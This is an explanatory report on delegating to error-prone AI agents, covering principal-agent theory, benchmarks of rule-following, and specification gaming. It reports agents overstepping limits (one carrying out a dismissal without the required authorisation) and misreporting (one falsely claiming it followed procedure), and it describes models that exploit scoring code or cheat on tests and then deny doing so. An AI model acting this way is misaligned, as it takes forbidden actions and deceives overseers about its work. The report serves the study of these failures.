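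The efficiency loss can make it better not to delegate. Suppose an old procedure pays every passenger the same wrong amount. With errors of up to $20, an agent that shares the airline's aims improves on the procedure only if the old amount differs from $50 by more than about $7.30. An agent that prefers $60 improves on it only if the difference is more than about $9.55. Huber and McCarty use this reasoning to explain legislative gridlock. A legislature and a president may both want to replace an existing policy but leave it in place because the agency would carry out the new one too badly.

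The compliance effect can cause gridlock even without an efficiency loss. If the same agency runs the old programme and would run the new one, its errors are equally large either way and cancel out of the comparison. But politicians must still consider whether they can get the agency to pursue the new policy. An airline that already uses an error-prone AI agent faces the same question whenever it changes its refund rules.

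The compliance effect depends on a conflict between what the principal wants and what the agent prefers. An agent that already prefers $50 needs no penalty to aim there, and a penalty can make its behaviour worse by making it too cautious. If the airline sets a $50 limit and the agent's errors reach $20, an agent that shares the airline's aims will target about $47.30 to reduce the risk of an accidental violation.

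### Which classic principles survive

Huber and McCarty developed the argument further in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) and concluded that standard principles of delegation theory no longer hold when bureaucratic capacity is low. In Jo's account of what their work implies for the ally principle, a legislature still does best to choose the agent whose aims are closest to its own, but if it cannot choose its agent, it should allow more discretion to one whose aims are distant than to one whose aims are close.

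The formulas in the book chapter produce the same pattern whenever the agent's preferred action is too far from the principal's for the penalty to close the gap. With errors of up to $20, the best limit is $56.88 for an agent that prefers $60 and $66.88 for one that prefers $70. The airline would rather employ the first agent, but it has to give the second a looser rule because that agent would try less hard to obey a tight one. The classic result that a larger bias calls for a tighter limit still holds among agents whose preferences are close enough to $50 for the penalty to make them aim for it.

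The relation between rules and inspection also changes. Stronger sanctions allow a looser rule when the agent is competent, but they first justify a tighter one when the agent is error-prone and has different aims. If errors reach $20 and the agent prefers $60, the best limit falls from $56.88 at a penalty of 5 to $53.75 at 10 and $50 at 16. The airline can relax the limit again, to $54 at a penalty of 20, only after the penalty is strong enough to bring the agent to $50. Huber and McCarty therefore expect politicians to write more detailed statutes as agencies become more capable, and to give weak agencies more leeway.

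Other models undermine the ally principle without assuming execution error. Jo and Rothenberg's *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* (2014) finds, as Jo did, that hierarchy alone is enough to undermine it. Jo's remedy is to appoint a supervisor who leans the opposite way from the subordinates, which works because subordinates deviate in the direction they prefer. This remedy does nothing in Huber and McCarty's model, where disobedience by subordinates appears as random error, equally likely in either direction.

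Anesi and Seidmann find another exception among fully competent agents. When the agent can face only a limited number of situations, a small increase in its bias usually leaves the number of permitted decisions unchanged and moves all of them in the direction of the bias. The principal removes the most extreme option only when the bias passes certain thresholds.

### Why principals may leave weak agents weak

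*Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* argues that politicians with weak bureaucracies are trapped, because they have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy or the other institutions that successful policymaking depends on, such as the courts.

The chapter's formula shows how such a trap could arise. Better detection or heavier penalties have very little effect on an agent that makes large errors. Doubling the penalty from 5 to 10 shifts the agent's aim by about $3.10 when errors reach $20, but by only $1.60 when they reach $40. Without a penalty, better execution does not improve compliance, because the agent aims at its preferred point however accurate it is. A politician who can improve only enforcement or only execution may find that neither change improves compliance much.

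The efficiency loss gives reason to doubt how far the trap extends. When losses grow with the square of the error, improving the worst agents reduces the loss most. Halving the largest error from $40 to $20 lowers the efficiency loss by 2.0, while halving it again to $10 lowers it by only 0.5. Huber and McCarty themselves write in the chapter that politicians should always prefer more capable bureaucrats. The trap applies more plausibly to courts, inspections and other means of control than to the accuracy of the agent's work. An airline may also escape it more easily than a government can, because it can replace its agent with a better model.

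Sisak and Swank (2026) describe a different trap, in which trust and effort reinforce each other. Politicians who adopt proposals they cannot judge for themselves give bureaucrats a reason to design them carefully, and the good results justify the trust. Bureaucrats put in little effort if politicians are quick to reject proposals, and the poor results then justify the distrust. Either situation can persist under otherwise identical conditions. This mechanism depends on effort, so it applies to an AI agent only if the quality of its work depends on whether it expects people to use it.

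### Evidence from governments

Direct evidence for the compliance effect is scarce. Huber and McCarty point to the growth of US legislation after the Pendleton Act, the Civil Service Reform Act of 1883, which began to replace political appointments with appointments on merit. Each two-year Congress made about 240 changes to the US Code on average in the ten years before the act, and around 340 in the following decade. By 1920, civil service rules covered 80% of the federal workforce, and each Congress was making more than 1,300 changes. Huber and McCarty warn against treating this as hard evidence that better agencies caused more legislation. Even if better agencies did cause it, the efficiency loss alone could explain why, because politicians have more reason to pass laws when agencies make fewer mistakes.

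In *Bureaucratic Circumvention*, Polga-Hecimovich (2013) studied what Latin American presidents do when they cannot rely on an agency. They may bypass it by creating a new body, hiring a private contractor or giving the work to the army. In the 1950s, for example, President Juscelino Kubitschek of Brazil used executive groups that reported directly to him. In a database of more than 35,000 presidential decrees, Polga-Hecimovich found that presidents bypassed agencies more often when the agency was less capable, its aims were further from the president's, the policy was more important, or the alternative was cheaper.

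In his model, competence can outweigh loyalty. The president compares agents by adding the squared distance between their aims and his own to the variance of their errors. Using the alternative agent also adds a cost, which matters less for important policies. Suppose an agency's preferred point is 0.5 away from the president's and its errors reach 4, for a total of 2.92. A contractor whose preferred point is 1 away but whose errors reach only 2 has a total of 1.67, so the president will choose the contractor unless the extra cost is too high. He may still choose a loyal but less capable agent if the more capable one's aims are far enough from his own.

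The decrees do not test the compliance effect. Polga-Hecimovich leaves penalties out of the model, so every agent aims at its own preferred outcome. Presidents would also have reason to avoid an error-prone agency even if it was trying its best to obey. The field has a broader measurement problem, too. *Bureaucratic autonomy and the policymaking capacity of United States agencies, 1998–2021* argues that scholars have failed to test theories of delegation with measures that capture what an agency's capacity consists of. For now, the case for the compliance effect rests mainly on the logic of the model that predicts it.

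### When one agent makes both kinds of error

If an agent is prone to misjudging situations, that is a reason to tighten its rules, because a narrower range of permitted actions limits the damage from a mistake. But tight rules have less influence on an agent that often breaks them by accident, because it gains less by trying to follow them. An agent that makes both kinds of error may therefore need a narrow rule and yet have little incentive to keep to it.

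This can happen even if the agent shares the airline's aims. Suppose it misreads a delay and concludes that the passenger should get $60, although the airline's rule allows $50. Its misjudgement puts it in the same position as Huber and McCarty's bureaucrat, who prefers a payment that the principal does not want. Execution errors make this disagreement harder to correct. If the agent trusts its own reading and its execution errors reach $20, a penalty of 5 with a 20% detection rate will not bring its aim below $56.88.

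Huber and McCarty's model does not cover an agent that both misjudges what to do and fails to carry out what it intends. It assumes that politicians and bureaucrats know equally well which policies will produce the outcomes they want. Huber and McCarty acknowledge that most theories of delegation reasonably assume the bureaucrat is better informed, and they leave the interaction between expertise and capacity to later work. Neither their model nor those theories start from an agent that knows less than its principal, as a refund agent that misreads the fare rules often does.

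The compliance effect also depends on two assumptions that may not hold for a learned agent. First, the agent must respond to penalties, which depends on how developers train it and who bears the sanction. Second, it must have a realistic idea of how often it makes slips. An agent that believes its errors never exceed $10, when they can reach $20, would respond to a penalty as a more accurate agent would, and a suitable limit could bring its aim down to $53.75. Overconfidence would make the agent easier to control in this case, although it makes a misreading more harmful.

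Huber and McCarty note that their results depend on the error having a single peak, with outcomes spread around the one the agent intended. An AI agent may instead enter the amount it intends nine times in ten and an unrelated amount the tenth time. Its intention then has no effect on the tenth payment or on the chance of a penalty for it. Its intention fully determines the other nine, so it has as much reason to obey as an agent that never makes errors. The penalty in the example would be enough to make it aim at $50, and lowering the limit to that amount would not backfire. The airline would still have to deal with the erroneous payments, which no penalty on the agent could prevent.

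## Writing permitted behaviour down in detail, and how well agents follow it

A narrow specification limits the damage from an agent's misjudgements only if the agent follows it. Whether a language model does so depends partly on the form the rules take. Four forms are common, and the airline's rule that refunds above $500 go to a supervisor could take any of them.

| Form | The $500 rule in that form | What the agent still has to do |
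|---|---|---|
| Policy text in the prompt | "Refunds above $500 require a supervisor's approval." | Notice that the rule applies and remember it when paying |
| Step-by-step procedure | "1. Open the booking. 2. Calculate the refund. 3. If it exceeds $500, send the case to a supervisor and stop. 4. Otherwise, pay it." | Carry out the steps in order and apply the test at step 3 |
| Checklist attached to the payment tool | The payment form has fields for the calculated amount, whether it exceeds $500, and the approval number. | Fill in the fields truthfully |
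| Developer's general document of conduct | "Respect the limits set by the business that deploys you." | Work out that a $700 refund breaches such a limit |

The airline writes the first three and can change them overnight. The model's developer writes the last and uses it in training, so it has to be general enough for every business that deploys the model. A checklist is weaker than a hard limit, because the agent can still pay out $700 if the payment system accepts the form whatever the agent enters.

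Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that prompts containing a company's policies can already reach about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) in commercial use. They also trained models to recall a company's policy from a short identifier, which shortened the prompt by up to 97%. A company that did this would save on every request, but it would have to retrain the model or add a correction to the prompt whenever a rule changed.

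### Why length has a cost

If an agent follows each of the \(n\) rules that apply to a case with probability \(p\), independently of the others, it follows all of them with probability \(p^n\). At \(p=0.99\), that is 61% for 50 rules and 13% for 200. To follow all 200 in 90% of cases, it would have to follow each one about 99.95% of the time. Only the rules that apply to the case count, so if an airline's handbook contains hundreds but a typical refund involves a dozen, an agent with \(p=0.99\) follows all dozen 89% of the time.

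Failures to follow different rules may not be independent. An agent that mistakes a non-refundable ticket for a refundable one may break the rules on the amount, the method of payment and the wording of the confirmation all at once. More cases are free of errors when failures coincide like this than when they are independent, and fewer are when each failure falls in a different case. With 50 rules, each followed 99% of the time, the share of cases without errors could be anything from 50% to 99%. Rules can also conflict, so that obeying one means breaking another, and the compliance rate for each rule, \(p\), may fall as the list grows.

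Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how quickly compliance falls as constraints are added. Fifteen models wrote short texts under 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a banned letter, and software checked the results. With one constraint, the models succeeded about 71% of the time. With eight, they met each constraint about 41% of the time but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5, the best model, met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer.

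Failures on different constraints were only weakly correlated. Correlations were strongest between constraints that depended on the same feature of the text, so a wrong sentence count broke every rule about sentences. The pooled figures still can't be multiplied, because the average mixes strong models with weak ones and easy constraints with hard ones. Raising 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below 5.7%.

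Models also differed in how often their failures occurred in the same texts. Across all the tests, Llama 3.1 405B met 46% of individual constraints, but only 12% of its texts complied fully. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42% of individual constraints, but 39% of its texts complied fully. An airline would usually prefer Gemini's pattern, because the errors are concentrated in fewer cases.

An extra rule that the agent ignores does harm only by making the agent less likely to follow the other rules, since without the extra rule the agent would have had discretion anyway. On the curve Vasileva fitted to the data, the average model follows about 3.3 rules out of eight and 3.5 out of twelve. Adding four rules therefore raises the number followed by about a quarter of a rule, while the chance of following any particular rule drops from 41% to 29%. If the original eight mattered more than the new four, the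 airline has made its specification worse by lengthening it. Stronger models can lose much less. For Claude 4.7 Opus, each added constraint lowered the success rate per constraint by only about 2%, compared with 8% for the average model.

Compliance also depended on the type of rule, falling twice as fast for structural constraints, such as a fixed number of sentences, as for lexical ones, such as a required word. Models had particular trouble with constraints they had to track throughout the text, and they often missed narrowly, for example by writing 48 words instead of 50. Vasileva interprets these near misses as a sign that the model understood the constraint but failed to maintain it, which would make them execution errors. If the same holds at the refund desk, an agent with a long list of rules should follow "quote the booking reference" more reliably than "keep goodwill payments during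 the call below $100 in total".

Vasileva also set 444 impossible tasks, in which two constraints contradicted each other. The models tended to break the same types of constraint. For example, they included a required word even though it contained a banned letter. If an airline's rules contradict each other, its agent may consistently resolve the conflict in a way the airline would not have chosen.

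### Hundreds of keywords and dozens of mixed rules

Models did better with much longer lists in an earlier experiment, but the instructions were simpler. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a benchmark in which a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. Of the 20 models tested, the best included 68% of the words when the list had 500. Most errors on long lists were omissions. The models were most likely to favour words near the top when the list had 150 to 200 words, so a principal could benefit from putting the important instructions first. That advantage shrank on the longest lists, where failures were spread more evenly.

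Newer models are far better at this task. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, reran the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three models from the original study performed much as before. Newer ones included every word on a 500-word list, so Arize extended it. GPT-5.5 still included about 99% of the words at 5,000, apart from one dip, though that leaves about 50 words missing. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750. Arize cautions that including named items does not prove that a model can follow every kind of instruction.

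Mixed rules are harder to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write an essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same, including a word-count range, an exact closing sentence and a fixed number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of essays with 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40 and none with 80. With 80 rules, no model met them all in more than 2% of essays. Presenting the rules as plain text, prose, a table or formatted bullets made no consistent difference across models.

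If failures were independent, Claude Sonnet 5's results would imply that it followed each rule 99.4% of the time with 10 rules on the list and 96.5% with 40. Its reliability per rule seems to have fallen as the list grew, even though the five harder rules made up a smaller share of it. Part of the drop may be due to having to fit dozens of required words within a fixed word count.

The results from Arize and Eliav are compatible because Arize measured the share of words that a model included, while Eliav measured how often a model met every rule. Eliav's measure is more relevant to a refund desk where one missed rule can mean a wrong payment. The number of instructions alone also predicts fairly well how often a model follows all of them, at least for short lists. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, used it to predict the performance of ten models with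 an error of about 10%.

### Conditions inside conditions

Refund policies usually contain exceptions to their exceptions. An airline might refund a cancelled flight in full, but pay nothing if the passenger accepted another flight, unless that flight arrived more than three hours late. To apply this rule, the agent has to resolve three nested conditions in the right order.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark generator, CC-Gen, to measure the effect of such nesting. It generates synthetic policies and matching requests, and it can vary how deeply the conditions are nested separately from the number of tasks. A policy with more tasks also requires the agent to work out more inputs for each task.

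| Model | Depth 1, 3 tasks | Depth 1, 12 tasks | Depth 3, 3 tasks | Depth 3, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 83% | 71% | 68% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 47% | 64% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that nesting conditions more deeply lowers success rates more than adding tasks does. In the table, the combination is much worse than either alone. Qwen-3-32B's success rate falls by 15 percentage points with deeper conditions, 12 with more tasks, and 72 with both. These models are now old, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. An airline could reduce the depth by writing each combination of circumstances as a separate line, but this would make its list longer.

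### Long handbooks in a simulated office

Writing exercises leave out much of what a refund agent does, such as searching records, reading messages and deciding whether it may act. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Surge AI, tested these together. It contained 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The requests were ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent had access to files, email, chat and other services. Every task changed some of the names, thresholds or procedures in the handbook, so an agent could not succeed by remembering an earlier version.

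Software then checked the final state of the files and services against an average of about 13 criteria per task. Some criteria covered what the agent had to do, and 28% covered what it had to avoid, such as changing unrelated calendar entries. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion.

The researchers tested 30 configurations of 20 models, with four attempts at each task. The best configuration, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 36.2% of attempts. The best from any other developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, an agent with the leading score would meet each one about 92% of the time, so an agent could do most of the work correctly and still have a low pass rate.

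Many attempts failed because they missed a single criterion. When Panavas and colleagues allowed one miss, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting rose from 21.9% to about 46%, and that of GPT-5.5 from 21.5% to about 32%. If failures had been independent, both scores would have risen to roughly 57%. The smaller increases suggest that failures clustered, either because some tasks were much harder than others or because one mistake broke several rules. The researchers warn against treating a single miss as trivial, because it often concerned an approval or a required halt.

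In one personnel task, only two named people could authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president ordered one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one of them, it looked for authorisation from the two people, found none and went ahead anyway. In a finance task, most of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning was sound. It checked who had approved a $7,500 item, but wrongly cleared it because it mistook the junior analyst who had incurred the expense for the company's financial controller.

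The handbook barred the agent from submitting a request to an insurer if a laboratory result was more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a request with a result that was one day too old, although the date was in the file's name. It had skipped the check and never opened the file, yet it reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Panavas and colleagues found such assurances in nearly every failed attempt.

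More reasoning did not reliably help. A higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3 percentage points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7. The researchers conclude that the models treated the handbook as one source among many, and that its influence faded as the task went on. The agents were told not to ask the user for clarification, so the benchmark may understate what an agent can do when a colleague can answer its questions.

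### Finding a rule and following it

Agents can break rules because they never read them. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare administration, found that across 6,750 attempts, agents opened an average of only 29.3% of the policies they needed. The average was 18.5% in attempts that failed because the agent did not comply with policy, and 66.4% in attempts that failed because the agent made something up. In the second group, agents had often read the policy and still entered information that contradicted it.

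Better access to the rules would help an agent that does not find them, but would do little for one that reads them and then skips a step. Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) came close to isolating the second problem in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They work for the company that makes Skilder, a system that gives agents tools and instructions according to their role, and they tested it in a customer support simulation.

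After a service outage, the company's policy required the agent to create a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. If the customer declined, the agent had to offer a 50% service credit. It could pay a refund of up to $500 only after the customer declined both. Six models attempted the task five times in each of three set-ups. In the first, the agent had every tool in one list. In the second, a coordinating agent passed the work to specialist agents. The third was Skilder.

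In one scenario, the customer declined the extension and demanded a refund. The agents recorded the required credit offer in only 20 of 30 attempts with the single list, 14 of 30 with the specialists and 20 of 30 with Skilder. They had retrieved the policy in all 90 attempts, so failure to find the rule cannot explain the omissions.

In a simpler scenario that required only the ticket and the extension, the agents' main failure was describing the extension to the customer without calling the tool that would record it. This resembles an execution error, and a supervisor reading only the conversation could easily miss it.

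In a third scenario, agents paid the refund too early in 9 of 30 attempts with the single list, 18 with the specialists and 5 with Skilder. The early refunds stopped entirely only when Stettler and colleagues added software that blocked a refund until the agent had completed the earlier steps. Each model made only five attempts in each set-up, so the differences between set-ups are uncertain. There is stronger evidence that agents can retrieve the policy and still not follow it, because this happened in all three set-ups.

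### Where imposed procedure helps

An experiment with a real shop gives some reason to think that procedure can make up for weak judgement. In *Project Vend* (June 2025), Anthropic reported that it had put a modified version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, and employees talked Claudius into selling products, particularly tungsten cubes, well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius" because the model had made too many mistakes to run the shop.

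The shop made money in the second phase, which Anthropic described that December. The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave more credit to procedures and better tools than to the AI "CEO" it had added to manage Claudius. Claudius received a customer database, a list of stock with purchase prices, and a web browser. It also had to research and calculate prices instead of guessing them, as it had before. An agent that has to look up the purchase price before quoting is less likely to sell at a loss, even if its commercial judgment has not improved.

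The experiment can't show how much the procedures contributed on their own, because Anthropic introduced them along with the new tools and additional agents, and there was only one shop.

The Skilder trials provide a larger comparison, in which a customer demanded a $1,200 refund from a support agent with a $500 limit. Agents with a general prompt and hints in the tool descriptions paid a refund in 54 of 60 attempts. When a specialist agent had the policy for its role in its own instructions, the system handled 57 of 60 correctly, by escalating the request and paying nothing. The specialist set-up also used extra model calls, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. But it did worst in the outage scenarios, so dividing the work was probably not enough by itself to produce the improvement.

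Other kinds of procedure helped less. Vasileva asked three models to plan before writing and found no reliable benefit. Telling them to check and revise their work raised the rate of full compliance by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the three, by 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and not at all for Claude 4.7 Opus. A procedure seems most useful when it supplies something the agent would otherwise lack, such as a purchase price or a spending limit, which a general instruction to be organised does not do.

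Vasileva also gave three models five attempts at each task and counted the task as a success if any attempt met every constraint. The success rate rose by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by more than 50. The models evidently made many of the same mistakes each time. Repetition therefore helps with random slips but not with consistent misreadings. It also requires a reliable way to recognise the successful attempt, which the airline may not have.

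### Rules or judgement

The companies that train these models differ in how much they emphasise rules. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to guide the conduct of its Claude models, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. But Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. It considers them most suitable where mistakes would be very severe, where the model's judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. The constitution includes a short list of absolute prohibitions for the gravest cases, such as helping someone build weapons capable of mass casualties.

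Anthropic objects to rules partly because the people who write them cannot foresee every situation. It also worries about what training on a rule that doesn't fit teaches a model. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation becomes emotional, even when this does not serve the person, may come to behave more generally as though protecting itself mattered more than helping. This second objection applies only to rules used in training, because a rule in an airline's prompt does not change the model itself.

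OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, gives more weight to an explicit order of authority. OpenAI's highest-level rules come first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product, then those of the user. OpenAI's reason is that broad goals can conflict and are too general to settle particular cases. The rules that nobody can override are mainly prohibitions, such as those against contributing to catastrophic harm. Many other matters are covered by defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI expects the model to consider the intention behind an instruction as well as its wording.

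Both companies therefore want rules for some purposes and judgement for others, and one of Anthropic's conditions for using rules is that judgement is unreliable. For an agent of limited competence, the choice depends on which produces fewer errors. Suppose a rule is right in a share \(f\) of cases, the agent follows it with probability \(p\), and the agent's unaided judgement is right in a share \(q\) of cases. If the agent is always wrong when it departs from the rule, the rule is better when \(fp>q\). A three-hour threshold for refunds that is right in 95% of cases and followed in 90% gives the correct result 85.5% of the time. That is better than unaided judgement that is right in 70% of cases, but worse than judgement that is right in 90%.

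The errors that remain under the threshold are also easier to predict. If a flight leaves two hours and fifty minutes late and a passenger misses the last ferry home, the passenger gets nothing, however good the claim. The airline can write an exception for such cases in advance, which it can't do for an agent that misjudges cases at random.

Exceptions still require some judgement from the agent. Some tasks in HANDBOOK.md included a message that legitimately overrode the handbook, such as an updated instruction from its author, and an agent that followed the old text would fail. In the dismissal task, the vice-president's email had no authority to override the handbook, but GPT-5.5 obeyed it. An agent that may depart from a rule for a good reason must be able to recognise such a reason, and principals often write detailed rules because the agent lacks that ability.

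## How agents satisfy a rule and defeat its purpose

An agent can obey every rule in its handbook and still produce the result the rules were meant to prevent. Suppose an airline rates its refund agent by the number of support tickets it closes. The airline wants passengers to receive the right refund, but counting correct refunds would require rechecking every case, while its support software counts closed tickets automatically. The agent can close more tickets by working faster, or by closing each one as soon as it sends a reply, whether or not the reply resolved the request.

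Closing unresolved tickets is an example of specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a rule or measure while defeating its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines it as behaviour that scores highly on an evaluation but that the model's developers or users did not intend. It is also commonly called reward hacking, though some researchers use that term only for gaming during training.

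Gaming arises because a specification can name only features that someone can observe, while its purpose also depends on features that no one can. Scoring well on the observable features often serves the purpose at first, since an agent that resolves more requests also closes more tickets. But selecting agents by those features can favour one that serves the purpose less well. Suppose a developer tries a careful and a hasty version of an agent on 100 requests each. The careful version closes 80 tickets and resolves 76 requests, while the hasty one closes 98 but resolves only 50. A developer who sees only the closures will keep the hasty version, even if neither version has any information about how the developer scores it. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded behaviour more likely, repeats this kind of selection many thousands of times.

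### What happens to the features left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about several attributes of the world but can include only some of them in the agent's objective. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the agent can raise one only by lowering another.

At the refund desk, let \(x\) stand for closures and \(y\) for correct refunds, measured so that a unit of each is worth the same to the airline. The airline values \(x+y\) but rewards only \(x\). Suppose limited resources require \(x^2+y^2\le 100\), the form of constraint that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used in an example about recommending online content.

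| Closures \(x\) | Correct refunds \(y\) | Value to the airline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5.0 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The agent's score improves in every row. The airline also gains until the two attributes are equal, but then it loses and ends up worse off than at the start. An airline that saw only the first three rows would conclude that closures were a good measure.

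Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible value. They also found conditions under which the principal's loss has no limit. Roughly, it must be impossible or undesirable to push the world too far in any direction, as happens when each further gain is worth less or takes more resources. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very far. In the table, correct refunds can't fall below zero, so the loss has a limit.

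The proofs assume that the objective never changes and that the agent pursues it to the end. An agent too weak to push closures past 7 would stop near the best row in the table, so this model gives some support to the idea that limited competence is protective.

### When a measure cannot be gamed

An airline might settle for an incomplete measure if improving it could never make the real result worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a precise condition. A policy is a complete way of behaving, and \(J_1\) and \(J_2\) are a policy's expected scores on the measure and on the true goal. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, \(\pi\) and \(\pi'\), for which

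\[
J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').
\]

Moving from \(\pi\) to \(\pi'\) improves the score and worsens the result. If no such pair of policies exists, the measure is unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or not, with no option in between. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. In this example, rooms can safely be left out of the reward only if their combined value is no greater than the value of each room included.

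The safe reward stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time, while another always cleans the kitchen. The reward for the attic and bedroom gives the first policy 0.5 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose any mixture of actions, the only unhackable measures are those that rank all policies exactly as the true goal does, and useless ones that give every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score well, or only those that are nearly free of randomness, does not avoid the problem.

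They also proved a more hopeful result for a finite list of policies, on which some informative but incomplete measure is always unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this result. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line. Having two policies that differ in these frequencies is not enough.

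An airline that allows its agent only a short list of procedures may not get the benefit of the second result, because the agent's execution errors can bring back the policies that the list excluded. An unreliable agent that follows a procedure on three runs out of five is in effect randomising, even if the airline never permitted it to.

The definition is stricter than most principals need. It counts a measure as hackable even if the agent would never find the damaging pair of policies, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable measure need not lead to hacking. They also assume a finite environment and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a milder definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies to measures that correlate with the true goal under some reference policy. Such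 a measure is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse, by the true goal, than the reference policy. The airline could use its present clerks as the reference and ask whether an agent trained on closures serves passengers worse than they do.

### The comparison with incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists know the same problem from contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue that faulty rewards are routine and largely unavoidable for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. People writing either one can't foresee every case, drafting takes effort, and some things that matter are too hard to describe or verify. The parties to a contract also leave some gaps deliberately because they expect to renegotiate when they know more, just as a developer expects to revise a reward.

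Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, it may be best to weaken the reward for the measurable ones. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest the same for AI. At the airline's refund desk, this could mean giving closures little or no weight. The airline would lose less by this than an employer might, because a software agent doesn't need a bonus to keep working, although its developer still needs some measure to train it on.

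People read unwritten terms into a contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for moving boxes with a worker paid only for moving boxes. If a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over, while the worker walks around it because breaking it would violate custom or draw objections from an employer or a court. The two authors conjecture that AI systems will also need to draw on such outside norms. Their comparison assumes that the gap between a rule and its purpose is mainly a problem of interpretation. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited, because an AI system does not bargain over its reward and in principle has only the aims its designer gives it. A conflict arises only when the stated reward and the designer's real aim diverge.

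Later language models can often infer a rule's unwritten terms but may still ignore them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited faults in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users would not want this. The models also disavowed such strategies when the evaluators asked about them. These examples are therefore hard to explain as misreadings of the task. METR had tested the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand to make them robust to cheating, but the newer models still found loopholes.

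### Whether limited competence protects

Limiting an agent's power to optimise is a recognised response to faulty objectives. Skalse and colleagues recommend it, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several other works on the idea. If this approach works, a principal with a weak agent already has some protection against them.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game. They varied the agents' ability by changing model size, training length, the precision of actions and the quality of observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Smaller models let a car merge onto the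 motorway, while larger ones stopped it on the slip road, which kept the other traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck.

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly once the model reached a certain size. In the video game, however, larger models flew better and both scores rose. The study used small agents trained for a single task, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

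Recent coding tests give conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification, and told the models to put the specification first. A model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases on one set of complex tasks, and more capable models generally cheated more. But newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

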